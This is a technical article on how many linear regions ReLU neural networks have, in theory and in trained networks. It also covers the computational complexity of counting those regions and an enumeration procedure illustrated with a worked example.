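The upper bounds above also hold for a convolutional layer if you count each output number as a neuron. But they can be very loose, because the neurons share weights and each depends on only a small patch of the image. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues derived bounds for convolutional networks, including the exact maximum for one layer. According to Huchette and colleagues, convolutional networks can have more regions per parameter than fully connected ones with the same input size and number of layers.

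Counting parameters instead of neurons also changes the case for depth. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (Su and Liu, 2026) shows that for fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs d and hidden layers T, the maximum grows like P to the power d · ⌈T/2⌉, where P is the number of parameters and the brackets mean rounding up. This is because two adjacent layers of width n need about n² weights between them, so a network with P parameters can't have two adjacent layers that are both as wide as P. The best design is roughly to alternate wide and narrow layers. Networks with one or two hidden layers therefore have the same growth rate, Pᵈ, and a third layer raises it to P²ᵈ.

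The same paper shows that piecewise-linear Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which put an adjustable piecewise-linear function on every connection, reach P to the power d · T regions. They can use extra parameters to add creases to each function without widening any layer.

Nakahara and colleagues study networks whose weights and biases can only be −1, 0 or 1, which saves memory. The folding construction uses only whole-number weights, and a network can multiply a signal by a whole number by adding up that many copies of it, so folding still works and the number of regions can still grow exponentially with depth. But the copies use up neurons and layers. For one input, width 16 and five layers of weights, the guaranteed number of regions falls from 65,536 to 16 in their version that alternates ReLU layers with purely linear ones. They show that doubling the width and then either squaring it or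 doubling the depth is enough to make up the difference.

### What the maximum does not tell you

A network with one layer usually has the maximum number of regions. Hyperplanes with randomly chosen weights are almost always in general position, so nearly every network with one layer of 16 neurons and four inputs has exactly 2,517 regions.

Layer sizes are a much weaker guide to the number of regions in a deep network. A network with four inputs and four layers of 16 units can have 614 billion regions. Another of the same shape has only the 2,517 regions of its first layer if the units in its later layers never switch, for instance because all their weights and biases are negative. Neither case requires exact weights. Montúfar and colleagues note that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of linear regions, so randomly chosen weights have some chance of reaching any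 number of regions that a construction reaches. They add that this chance may be very small, and networks with typical random weights do have far fewer regions than the maximum.

You can use a network's weights to get a tighter upper bound on its number of regions. Serra and colleagues' bound is tighter if a layer's weight matrix has low rank, meaning its rows span fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. Huchette and colleagues describe a later version by Serra and Ramalingam that also leaves out neurons that can't switch between active and inactive.

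A large maximum also doesn't mean that the architecture can represent every function with that many pieces. The tent network with 20 neurons has 61 weights and biases, including those of its output. A general function of one input with 1,024 pieces takes 2,048 numbers to describe: 1,023 creases, 1,024 slopes and one starting value. So the network can produce only a small family of these functions. In the tent construction, each piece is a mirror image of the one before it.

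## How many regions trained networks have

Trained networks usually have about as many regions as a single layer with the same number of neurons, however many layers they have. Four layers of 16 neurons can have 614 billion regions on four inputs, but in practice they have about 624,000, close to the 679,121 of a single layer of 64 neurons. The evidence is a theorem about random weights and a growing set of exact counts, some of which cover the whole input space and some only a flat slice of it.

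### The average over random weights

Training starts from random weights, so the first thing to know is how many regions a random network has. Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper bound on the average in 2019. Take a network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is at least d, and a cube in the input space. The expected number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

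(T · N)ᵈ / d!

The number of layers does not appear in this bound. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The weights have a probability density, so no exact value or exact relation among them has a positive probability.
- The biases have one too, even given all the weights.
- Gradients are moderate. There is a constant C_grad such that, for every neuron, every input and every m ≥ 1, the average of the mth power of the gradient's length is at most C_gradᵐ.
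- Biases are spread out. There is a constant C_bias such that the joint density of any k biases, given all other weights and biases, is at most C_biasᵏ.

T and the minimum size of the cube depend only on C_grad and C_bias. The theorem also doesn't cover networks with shared weights, including convolutional networks.

With one input, a new region can start only where a neuron switches, so the number of regions is at most one more than the number of switches. As the input moves along an interval, a neuron's weighted sum, without its bias, rises and falls, and the neuron switches whenever the sum crosses a level set by the bias. If that level is random, the expected number of switches is at most C_bias times the total distance the sum moves up and down, which is its average steepness times the length of the interval. A neuron in the tenth layer therefore adds no more switches than one in the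 first, unless its sum is steeper. With d inputs, the same holds along every line, which suggests a count of order Nᵈ per unit of volume.

The bound doesn't limit stacked tents because each copy doubles the slope, which reaches 1,024 after ten copies. The slope doesn't grow like this with ordinary random weights. Each weight usually has a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, and C_grad then has a limit that depends only on the sum of 1/width over the layers. For layers of equal width, this sum is depth divided by width, so depth matters a little in a network that is narrow and very deep.

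The theorem's constant can be large. In Hanin and Rolnick's experiments, the biases have a standard deviation of 0.001, so their density peaks at about 400, and the bound from the argument above is hundreds of switches per neuron per unit of length for a network with one input. But multiplying all biases by the same number only stretches the pattern of regions and leaves their total unchanged. Hanin and Rolnick expect at most about Nᵈ/d! regions over the whole input space, roughly the count for a single layer of N neurons. They don't prove this, but they argue that within a region formed by earlier layers, a neuron's boundary is a random hyperplane whose direction and steepness have the same spread in every layer, so each neuron should add about as many regions whichever layer it is in.

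### Slices through networks trained on images

C_grad and C_bias are not guaranteed to stay small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tracked the number of regions while training fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They counted the regions in the plane through the origin and two random training images, and averaged over five planes and ten training runs. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), it fell slightly and then recovered, staying close to its starting value throughout.

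A companion paper by Hanin and Rolnick (2019), *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found the same along lines through the origin and a training image. Each line crossed about N regions at the start of training, and the count stayed within a small factor of that number while the networks reached 95–98% test accuracy.

These networks may not have needed more regions. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on data that could be fitted only by memorising it. When they replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, the number of regions along a line rose slightly. They also trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in the plane with random binary labels. These networks started with about 4,608 regions, which is half the square of their 96 neurons, and gained more when they had more to memorise. But the count stayed within a small multiple of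 its starting value at every learning rate they tried, and changing the scale of the initial weights made little difference.

### Why training misses the rich constructions

Networks with exponentially many regions are fragile. Hanin and Rolnick illustrate this with a sawtooth network that makes 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 neurons. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases destroys most of its linear regions.

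You can see the mechanism in the stacked tents. If every tent peaks at 0.9 instead of 1, with slopes of 1.8 and −1.8, ten copies give 628 pieces instead of 1,024, because some peaks no longer reach the level at which a later neuron switches. With a peak of 0.5, later copies add no creases, and only 2 pieces are left. For ten copies, pieces start to disappear once the peak falls by about 0.002, and each further copy halves this margin.

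Training can also fail to find solutions with far fewer pieces than this. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with three layers of equal width to reproduce functions of one input with a known number of pieces. A run succeeded if the error was at most 0.02 at every point of a fine grid. A function with 4 pieces needs at least 2 neurons, according to the formula for the maximum number of pieces, but the smallest networks that learned it reliably had 108. For 16 pieces, the formula's minimum was 5 neurons and the smallest reliable networks had 144. No network learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 neurons. The error limit is strict, and longer training might lower these thresholds, but the gap between what the networks could represent and what they learned is very wide.

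### Complete counts

A slice shows only part of a network, but Gaines and Bi counted every region in the whole input space for small networks with two to five inputs. They trained each network for ten epochs to tell apart three clusters of random points. For each combination of depth, width and number of inputs, they repeated this five times with new data.

The table compares their averages for four layers of 16 neurons with the exact count for one layer of 64 and the product bound for the four-layer architecture.

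| Inputs | Four layers of 16, trained | One layer of 64 | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 2,081 | 352 million |
| 3 | 54,900 | 43,745 | 236 billion |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 5.03 million | 8,303,633 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |

The trained counts are between 61% and 126% of the one-layer count. The product bound exceeds them by a factor of 165,000 with two inputs and about 450 million with five. The bound may be loose, but that explains little of the gap, because folding produces 614 billion regions with four inputs, about a million times the trained count.

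Hanin and Rolnick's estimate is therefore good, but it is not a strict limit. For 64 neurons and three inputs it gives 43,691 regions, and the trained networks had a quarter more than that.

The estimate fails for very narrow layers. One layer of 16 neurons with four inputs has 2,517 regions. Gaines and Bi's networks with two layers of 8 neurons had 2,245 on average, but those with four layers of 4 had only 448, probably because of the bottleneck effect.

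The number of regions also varies a lot between narrow deep networks, whereas single-layer networks have no such variation. Networks with five inputs and four layers of 4 neurons had 1,207 regions on average, with a standard deviation of 1,154. Hanin and Rolnick had suspected that depth would affect the variation between networks more than the average.

The networks were trained for only ten epochs on an easy task, separating three clusters, so these counts may reflect the initial weights more than anything the networks learned. The search also seems to miss a region occasionally, because one layer of 16 neurons with three inputs should have exactly 697 regions, and Gaines and Bi report an average of 696.8. This error is too small to affect the comparison.

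### When the count collapses

Qi and colleagues found much larger changes during training. They trained three layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square with random labels, using up to 50,000 epochs, and counted all regions that meet the square. The networks started with about 1,151 regions. These are the averages over five runs:

| Training points | After 100 epochs | After 10,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
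|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,219 | 1,950 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,511 | 3,929 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,288 | 2,774 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,457 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 289 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 | 68 | 41 |

As the task gets more complex, the trained network uses fewer regions, which Qi and colleagues call expressivity saturation. The increases are compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's results, since even the highest count, 4,341, is less than four times the starting value and far below the product bound of 148 million for this architecture. The fall to 41 is surprising because Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with the same layer sizes on the same kind of data and generally saw little change.

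The most likely explanation is that the networks with 10,000 points failed to fit them. Qi and colleagues report that these networks formed no effective decision boundary. A network of this size has about 2,300 weights and biases, far too few to memorise 10,000 patternless labels with any ordinary training method. It can still keep its average error down by giving nearly the same scores everywhere, and a nearly constant function needs few regions. The rise in regions from 200 to 500 points fits this explanation, because memorising more points takes more regions as long as it succeeds. Hanin and Rolnick also found that the number of regions rose with the amount of memorisation until the task became too hard and training failed.

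Failed fitting may not fully explain the collapse. For 5,000 points, Qi and colleagues also replaced Adam, their usual training algorithm, with plain stochastic gradient descent. After 10,000 epochs this network had 962 regions, against 452 with Adam. They count both as collapsed, but 962 is only about a sixth below the starting value, so the choice of algorithm matters. At 10,000 points, adding a skip connection did not prevent the collapse, and a network with both a skip connection and twice the width ended with 98 regions. But even that wider network has only about 8,600 weights and biases. A better test would be to train a network large enough to memorise all 10,000 labels and see whether its region count still falls.

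The count also falls when a neuron's boundary moves out of the square, even if the region still exists elsewhere. The starting counts differ by only a few regions between runs, far less than independent random weights normally produce in a deep network. The five runs may have started from nearly the same weights, which would make them weaker evidence than five independent runs.

With three inputs, the decline was milder. Networks with three layers of 32 neurons started with about 12,657 regions. After 100 epochs, they had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 random points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. Networks with three layers of 16 neurons gained regions when trained on up to 50,000 points and lost them with 70,000 or more.

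Region counts rose when the data had a pattern to learn. Qi and colleagues used two artificial sets of 1,000 points each, one with two interlocking crescents and one with five classes arranged in rings. Over 100 epochs, networks with three layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons ended with between 1.5 and 2.3 times as many regions as they had at the start, although the count often fell from one measurement to the next. These changes are small compared with the worst-case bounds, but an increase by a factor of two is common.

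### Layer sizes, skip connections and the training task

Serra and colleagues made some of the first exact counts, on networks with two hidden layers and 22 neurons in total. They trained ten networks on MNIST for each way of dividing the neurons between the layers, and counted every region in the cube where all 784 pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Networks with a wide first layer and a narrow second one had more regions than the reverse, as the bottleneck effect in their upper bound suggests. Among networks with at least four neurons in each layer, the number of regions was related to accuracy. But a layer of one or two neurons made a network inaccurate even if it had many regions. They treat this as initial evidence only. Layer widths affect both the count and the accuracy, so the relationship doesn't show that extra regions improve a network.

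Skip connections raise the number of regions in untrained networks. For each of six architectures, Joyce and Verschelde compared 50 random networks with skip connections and 50 without. Networks with six layers of 5 neurons averaged 206.8 regions with skip connections and 117.7 without. For three layers of 4, the averages were 52.3 and 42.4. All six differences were statistically significant. They suggest that a layer after a skip connection can use signals from two earlier layers to place its boundaries, so the boundaries are more likely to cut existing regions. The result also fits the low counts that Gaines and Bi found in narrow networks, since skip connections prevent the bottleneck effect.

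Joyce and Verschelde trained networks with five layers of four neurons on four functions of two inputs, ten times each. Networks with skip connections had more regions on average than those without at every stage of training.

The number of regions also depends on the training task. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares networks trained on labelled images with self-supervised networks, which learn without labels by giving similar outputs to altered copies of the same image. It counts regions near the data, in a plane through three images from different classes. On MNIST, a classifier trained with labels had 12,817 regions and 88.0% accuracy. SimCLR, a self-supervised method that also pushes the outputs for different images apart, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy. On FashionMNIST, a harder set of clothing images, the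 classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy, while SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 75.7% accuracy.

The accuracies differ by more than four points, which is not negligible, though Muthivhi and van Zyl describe them as comparable. A fairer comparison is with SupCon, a supervised method, when it had an accuracy of 83.7% and 7,200 regions. This reduces SimCLR's advantage from a factor of three to 1.7. Another self-supervised method, MoCo, had 8,731 regions on MNIST with an accuracy of only 66.4%. Training without labels doesn't reliably give a network that is both simple and accurate.

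The counts also changed differently over the 100 epochs. SupCon's count on MNIST rose by 137% in the first ten epochs. The self-supervised networks lost regions at first. SimCLR and MoCo then gained them steadily, while SimSiam and BYOL, which never push outputs apart, gained few and later merged some.

### Why a low count can still be enormous

Nᵈ/d! is low compared with the worst case, but the number of inputs, d, is the exponent. For one layer of 64 neurons, a third input multiplies the number of regions by 21, a fourth by 16 and a fifth by 12. In Gaines and Bi's four-layer networks, the same additions multiplied it by 26, 11 and 8. With ten inputs, the single layer has 184 billion regions. If trained deep networks continue to follow the one-layer formula, their lists become impractical at around the same number of inputs, and removing layers would not help.

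For image inputs, the numbers are far too large to list. With 10,000 neurons and 784 inputs, Nᵈ/d! has more than 1,200 digits. If there are more inputs than neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's theorem gives only 2ᴺ per unit of volume, which is no better than counting all conceivable patterns. For example, they estimate that in an MNIST network with three layers of 64 neurons, a plane through the input space meets about 18,000 regions. For the whole space, their theorem doesn't rule out all 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, patterns, so a modest count in a slice doesn't show that the full list is short.

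### Where the data lie

Almost all regions of a network with more than a few inputs contain no data. Gaines and Bi trained one layer of 128 neurons on the California Housing data, which has eight inputs and 20,640 examples. Such a network has about 1.5 trillion regions by the one-layer formula, so at least 99.999998% of them contain no examples.

The examples can still share regions or lie in separate ones. Joyce and Verschelde recorded how many test images fell into a region that also contained a training image. They used MNIST, greyscale versions of the small photographs in CIFAR-10, and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. These are averages over 50 networks without skip connections:

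| Data | Test images | Four layers of 8 | Three layers of 16 | Three layers of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 9,970 | 9,349 | 3,201 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 9,125 | 2,437 | 7 |
| SVHN | 26,032 | 24,983 | 12,533 | 175 |

Nearly every test image shares a region with a training image in networks with 32 neurons, but almost none of the CIFAR-10 test images do in networks with 96, even though there are 50,000 training images. These networks are tiny by current standards, so in a larger one practically every image would probably have its own region. Skip connections reduced the sharing further, from an average of 3,201 to 2,140 for three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST.

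The walls of these regions are close to the data. The distance from an input to the nearest wall is the smallest ratio, over all neurons, of the absolute value of the neuron's sum to the length of its gradient. Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance at 10,000 points in networks trained on MNIST. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, growing early on and then shrinking. Results were similar for training images, test images and random points with the same mean and variance in each pixel, so the data did not lie unusually far from the walls.

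Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, where a neighbour is a region on the other side of a shared wall. In all three networks they trained on real data, regions containing training examples tended to have more than 2d neighbours. One was the California Housing network. The other two were the final layers of image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which took 5 and 10 inputs respectively from the layers before them.

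Only the MNIST comparison covers every region. For the other two networks, Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions, then added any regions the search had missed that contained sampled examples. In the housing network, 8 million is about one region in 190,000. The search spreads outwards from its starting point, so the empty regions it found are not a random sample.

In the two classifiers, regions with data were also unbounded more often than regions in general, but in the housing network, which predicts prices, they were unbounded less often. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs most of its boundaries between the classes, which leaves many examples in the outer regions. A network that predicts a number has to bend its function around the examples.

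## Why no fast counting method is expected

Exact counts so far come from small networks or thin slices, and faster computers help only a little. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, gives strong reasons to think no method can quickly count the regions of every network.

### NP, #P and polynomial space

A method is called fast here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the length of its input. For region counting, the input is the list of the network's weights and biases, written out in digits.

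*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an example of a problem with no known fast method. The problem is to decide, from a record of who is friends with whom on Facebook, whether there are 300 people who are all friends with each other. You can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying them all.

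NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, like this one, where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. In coNP, every "no" answer has such a certificate. #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, where the task is to count the certificates. A program limited to polynomial space can use only a polynomial amount of memory, but may still run for an exponential number of steps.

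The P versus NP question, whether NP-hard problems have fast methods, was still open in December 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability that they don't at 96%. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as NP-hard ones, and nobody knows whether they have fast methods either (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

### One hidden layer

In this section, a hidden layer is any layer with a ReLU, so the 13-region network has two. A network with one hidden layer computes a constant plus a sum of terms aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·v + bᵢ), where v is the input. Stargalla and colleagues show that you can quickly tell whether such a network has more than one region.

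Each neuron creases the function along its hyperplane, and creases can cancel only if they lie on the same hyperplane, so you group the neurons by hyperplane. Within a group, each neuron's weights and bias are a multiple cᵢ of those of one chosen neuron, and the crease vanishes exactly when the sum of aᵢ|cᵢ| over the group is zero. For max(0, x) − max(0, −x), the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, and the function is x. If all creases vanish, the function has one region by the function-based definitions (R3 to R6). Any neuron with a nonzero weight already makes two activation regions (R1 and R2), so the question is trivial for those definitions.

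Exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions. The proof is a reduction from counting the pieces into which given hyperplanes through the origin cut the space, which Nathan Linial proved #P-complete in 1986. The network built from the hyperplanes is the sum of the neurons max(0, wᵢ·v), where wᵢ is a normal vector to the i-th hyperplane. The sign of each wᵢ is chosen so that wᵢ·v is positive at one fixed point that lies on none of the hyperplanes.

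For the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 0 and the point (1, 1), this gives

f = max(0, x) + max(0, y) + max(0, x + y).

The lines cut the plane into six pieces, and f has a different slope on each: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2), (1, 2) and (0, 1). So all six region counts are 6. If the third neuron were max(0, −x − y) instead, all three neurons would be off only at the origin, which would add a seventh activation region with no area.

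The slopes differ in general too. If two pieces had the same slope, the vectors wᵢ of the neurons that are on only in the first piece would have the same sum as those of the neurons that are on only in the second. But at a point v inside the first piece, wᵢ·v is positive for every neuron in the first group and negative for every neuron in the second, so the sums can't be equal. A fast method for counting regions would therefore solve Linial's problem.

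However, the hard cases are special. Linial uses one hyperplane, xᵢ = xⱼ, for each edge of a graph, and many of these hyperplanes meet in ways that random ones almost never do. For almost all weights, the formula S(n, d) immediately gives the number of regions of a one-layer network.

### From a logical formula to a network

Even with only two hidden layers, it is hard to tell whether a network has one region or two. Stargalla and colleagues prove this using satisfiability (SAT), a standard NP-complete problem. A SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "x or not y", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Wang had used SAT in the same way, but for networks whose depth grows with the number of inputs.

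Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that each choice is a corner of a cube. For a formula with n variables, the network has n inputs and does the following:

1. For each clause, a first-layer neuron computes a penalty, which is 1 minus the values of the clause's terms, or 0 if that is negative. For "x or not y" it is max(0, 1 − x − (1 − y)). At a corner, the penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false.
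2. Four more first-layer neurons per variable compute the distance from that input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Call the sum of these distances s. It is zero only at the corners.
3. The single second-layer neuron computes f = max(0, ε − s − all penalties), with ε = 1/(n + 1).

If a corner satisfies the formula, s and all penalties are 0 there, so f = ε. Since f is 0 far from the cube, f has at least two regions.

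If no corner satisfies the formula, then for any input, some clause is false at the nearest corner. Moving from that corner to the input changes the clause's terms by at most s in total, so the penalty is still at least 1 − s. The sum inside the last ReLU is then at most ε − s − (1 − s) = ε − 1, which is negative. So f is zero everywhere and has one region.

The distances in step 2 are necessary. The four clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y" can't all be true, yet every penalty is 0 at (1/2, 1/2). Without s, f would be positive there, but subtracting s = 1 lowers the sum from 1/3 to −2/3.

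The formula "not x, and (x or y)" is satisfiable, and its only solution is x = 0, y = 1. Its network has ten neurons in the first layer. The network's function is zero everywhere except on a peak of height 1/3 centered at (0, 1). The peak has six sloping faces, so the function has seven linear regions, counting the flat region around it. Adding the clause "not y" makes the formula unsatisfiable and removes the peak.

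Deciding whether a network has more than one region is therefore NP-hard for R3 to R6. It is also in NP, because two activation patterns with different formulas, each on a region with nonzero area, certify a "yes" answer. The problem stays NP-hard for networks with more hidden layers. Deciding whether a network has more than K regions is also NP-hard for any fixed K.

Unlike the one-layer proof, this one doesn't depend on exact coincidences among the weights. The sum inside the last ReLU either reaches 1/(n + 1) somewhere or stays at or below −n/(n + 1) everywhere, so small enough changes to the weights don't affect the answer.

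*Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) shows that deciding whether a network always outputs zero is NP-hard when each input must be 0 or 1, even with only three hidden neurons. With real-valued inputs, the question would be easy for a network that small, since its three hidden neurons and output neuron have only 16 on/off combinations to check.

### Few regions can still be hard to count

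A network built from an unsatisfiable formula has one linear region, and confirming that is as hard as proving that the formula has no solution. The difficulty comes from the number of activation regions. Each variable's four distance neurons switch at 0, 1/2 and 1, dividing that input's range into four intervals, so a network with n variables has at least 4ⁿ activation regions. With 20 variables, it has at least 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, even if its output is zero everywhere.

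With a third hidden layer, the number of regions determines the number of solutions. The number of faces on each peak of f normally depends on the formula. Stargalla and colleagues use the extra layer to take the minimum of f and a function with a lower, standard peak at every corner. At each satisfying corner, only the standard peak remains, and it has exactly 2ⁿ faces. A formula with k solutions then gives 1 + k · 2ⁿ open connected regions (R4). In the example with one solution, the count falls from seven to five. Counting the regions would therefore give k, which is #P-hard to compute.

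### Approximate counts

The same network shows that the number of regions is hard even to estimate. The network has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 regions if the formula has a solution. A fast method that never overestimates and always returns more than 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the true number would return at most 1 in the first case and more than 1 in the second, so it would solve SAT. Even an approximation this crude is therefore NP-hard for R3 to R6 with three or more hidden layers.

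For two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues add up k copies of the formula network, each with its own inputs. If the formula has a solution, each copy can be zero or nonzero independently of the others, which gives at least 2ᵏ regions. If it has no solution, there is still only one region. Because k can grow almost in proportion to the number of inputs n, for example as n⁰·⁹, the unavoidable error is still almost exponential. Fast randomised methods are not expected either, because one that came within 25% of the true count three times out of four would give a fast randomised method for all of NP.

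These results don't cover activation regions. Nobody knows whether a fast method can estimate the count for one hidden layer to within a polynomial factor, because the same question is unresolved for hyperplanes.

### A lower bound that lost its premise

NP-hardness doesn't establish how slow a method has to be, so Stargalla and colleagues relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that no method solves SAT with three terms per clause and n variables in 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps. The exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n, as in 2 to the power √n. They convert a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs, so under the hypothesis no 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ method could count the linear regions (R3 to R6) of networks with two or more hidden layers.

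That argument no longer works, because OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in 2026, as Aaronson reports. The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to count regions, because the construction turns a region counter into a SAT solver, not the other way round. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, since they assume only that P ≠ NP.

### Comparing two networks

Two networks compute the same function exactly when their difference is zero everywhere, and a single network can compute that difference. With one hidden layer, you can check this quickly by testing whether all creases cancel and then evaluating the difference at d + 1 points that don't lie in a common hyperplane. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete, because comparing a formula network with one that always outputs zero decides whether the formula is unsatisfiable. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence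 Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) showed that proving two networks equal up to a given error is also coNP-complete.

Restricting the architecture can help. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) gives a polynomial-time test of whether two networks compute the same function, for networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. It works for almost all weights. The paper describes every way to change the weights without changing the function, so the test only has to check whether one of these changes turns one network's weights into the other's. The formula networks don't meet the width condition, since they have more than four first-layer neurons per input.

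### Little memory or few inputs

Counting activation regions takes little memory. A program can go through the on/off combinations one at a time, use linear programs to check whether each one occurs and whether its region has an area, and add one to a counter when both are true, without storing the list. For 64 neurons, this means checking about 18 quintillion combinations, but the counter needs only 65 binary digits.

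Affine regions (R6) are harder to count because different patterns can have the same formula, and remembering every formula already seen could take exponential memory. Stargalla and colleagues instead go through every formula that could occur. The network's weights limit how many digits a formula's coefficients can have, and the program searches for a pattern that produces each candidate. This proves that polynomial space is enough, but the program would be too slow to use in practice. For the 13-region network, the limit is at least 192 binary digits for each numerator and denominator, and the program would try all combinations to find the network's seven formulas.

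For the other three definitions, it is not known whether polynomial space is enough. Exponential-time methods exist for open connected regions. For convex regions (R3), it is not known whether any finite method exists, because there are infinitely many ways to divide the space.

Having few inputs makes a bigger practical difference. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show that a program can list all activation regions with nonzero volume in about nᴸᵈ steps, times a polynomial factor, for a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each. This is polynomial time if L and d are fixed.

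The exponent still grows with d, and evidence suggests that this is unavoidable. Froese and colleagues turn the search for k mutual friends, one from each of k groups, into a question about a network with only k inputs. Each input selects a person, and the output reaches its highest possible value only if all the selected people are friends with each other. This makes it unlikely that any algorithm has a running time equal to a fixed power of the network's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on d. Stargalla and colleagues extend this result to counting the linear regions of networks with two or more hidden layers. Froese and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that plain enumeration is essentially optimal for checking a network's outputs. That claim relies on the exponential-time hypothesis, which is unproven, so much smaller exponents may still be possible.

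### Networks trained by gradient descent

All these hardness results concern the worst case. Assuming P and NP differ, they rule out a method that is fast for every network, but not one that is fast for trained networks. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for such a method because trained networks seem to have relatively few regions.

A network with few linear regions isn't necessarily easy to count, as the formula networks with one region show. Trained networks may be easier for a different reason. They usually have about as many linear regions as activation regions, whereas a formula network can have trillions of activation regions and one linear region. A program that lists activation regions would therefore do little unnecessary work on a trained network. Its running time would still grow with the length of the list, and no one has found a formula that gives the exact count for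 a trained deep network without listing its regions.

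## Listing regions by crossing from one to the next

A program can list a network's regions by starting in any one of them and crossing walls into new ones until it finds no more. The work then grows with the number of regions that exist, not with the number of conceivable patterns. *Hyperplane arrangements in polymake* (2020), which describes software for polyhedral geometry, gives an example in which 15 hyperplanes have 32,768 conceivable patterns but make only 370 regions. Listing those regions took 8 seconds by crossing from one to the next and 324 seconds by brute force.

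### The procedure

Gaines and Bi's version has five steps:

1. Run any input through the network and record its activation pattern. Put the pattern on a list and in a queue.
2. Take a pattern from the queue and compute its region's inequalities, one per neuron, with the layer-by-layer formulas.
3. For each neuron, solve a linear program (maximise a linear function under linear inequalities) to find out whether its inequality forms a wall of the region or merely follows from the others.
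4. For each wall, flip that neuron's state. This gives the pattern of the region on the other side. If the pattern is new, add it to the list and the queue.
5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

Step 3 tests each inequality aᵢ·v ≤ cᵢ, where v is the input, by maximising aᵢ·v with that inequality loosened to aᵢ·v ≤ cᵢ + 1 and the others unchanged. If the maximum is greater than cᵢ, some points past this boundary satisfy all the other inequalities, so the region has a wall there. Otherwise the inequality is redundant. Keeping the loosened inequality ensures that the maximum is always finite.

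Qi and colleagues used the same kind of loop for their counts, but kept only the regions that meet a chosen square or cube.

### The first steps on the worked network

The input (0.2, 0.2) has the pattern 1100. Its region is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2). These are the four tests:

| Neuron | Inequality | Maximise | Limit | Maximum | Pattern across the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
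| h1 | x ≥ 0 | −x | 0 | 1 | 0100 |
| h2 | y ≥ 0 | −y | 0 | 1 | 1000 |
| h3 | x + y ≤ 1 | x + y | 1 | 1/2 | no wall |
| f | x + y ≤ 1/2 | x + y | 1/2 | 1 | 1101 |

The inequality for h3 is redundant because x + y never exceeds 1/2 in the triangle. Flipping h3 gives 1110, a real region that starts at x + y = 3/2 and doesn't touch the triangle. To get there you have to pass through 1101 and 1111. Region 1110 exists because turning h3 on changes the output neuron's sum from x + y − 1/2 to 3/2 − x − y, which changes the fourth inequality.

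Checking only that a flipped pattern exists would still give the right list of regions, but it would wrongly mark 1100 and 1110 as neighbours. With no check, the program would list all 16 patterns, including the three that no input produces.

The program reaches 0000, 0101, 1001 and 1111 from the triangle's three neighbours, then 0111, 1011 and 1110 from those four, and finally 0110 and 1010. By then it has solved 13 × 4 = 52 linear programs and found 13 regions with 19 walls between them.

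### Why the search reaches every region

A straight line from a point inside the starting region to a point inside any other region passes through finitely many regions. If the line hits a corner, where it could pass from one region to another without crossing a wall, you can move one endpoint slightly so that it misses the corner. The regions along the line then form a chain of neighbours from the first to the last, and the search finds them one after another.

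This argument works for any weights, but step 4 also assumes that only one neuron switches at each wall. A neuron's sum changes continuously, so the neuron can switch at a wall only if its sum is zero there. For almost all weights, only one neuron has a sum of zero along the whole wall. Gaines and Bi assume weights of this kind.

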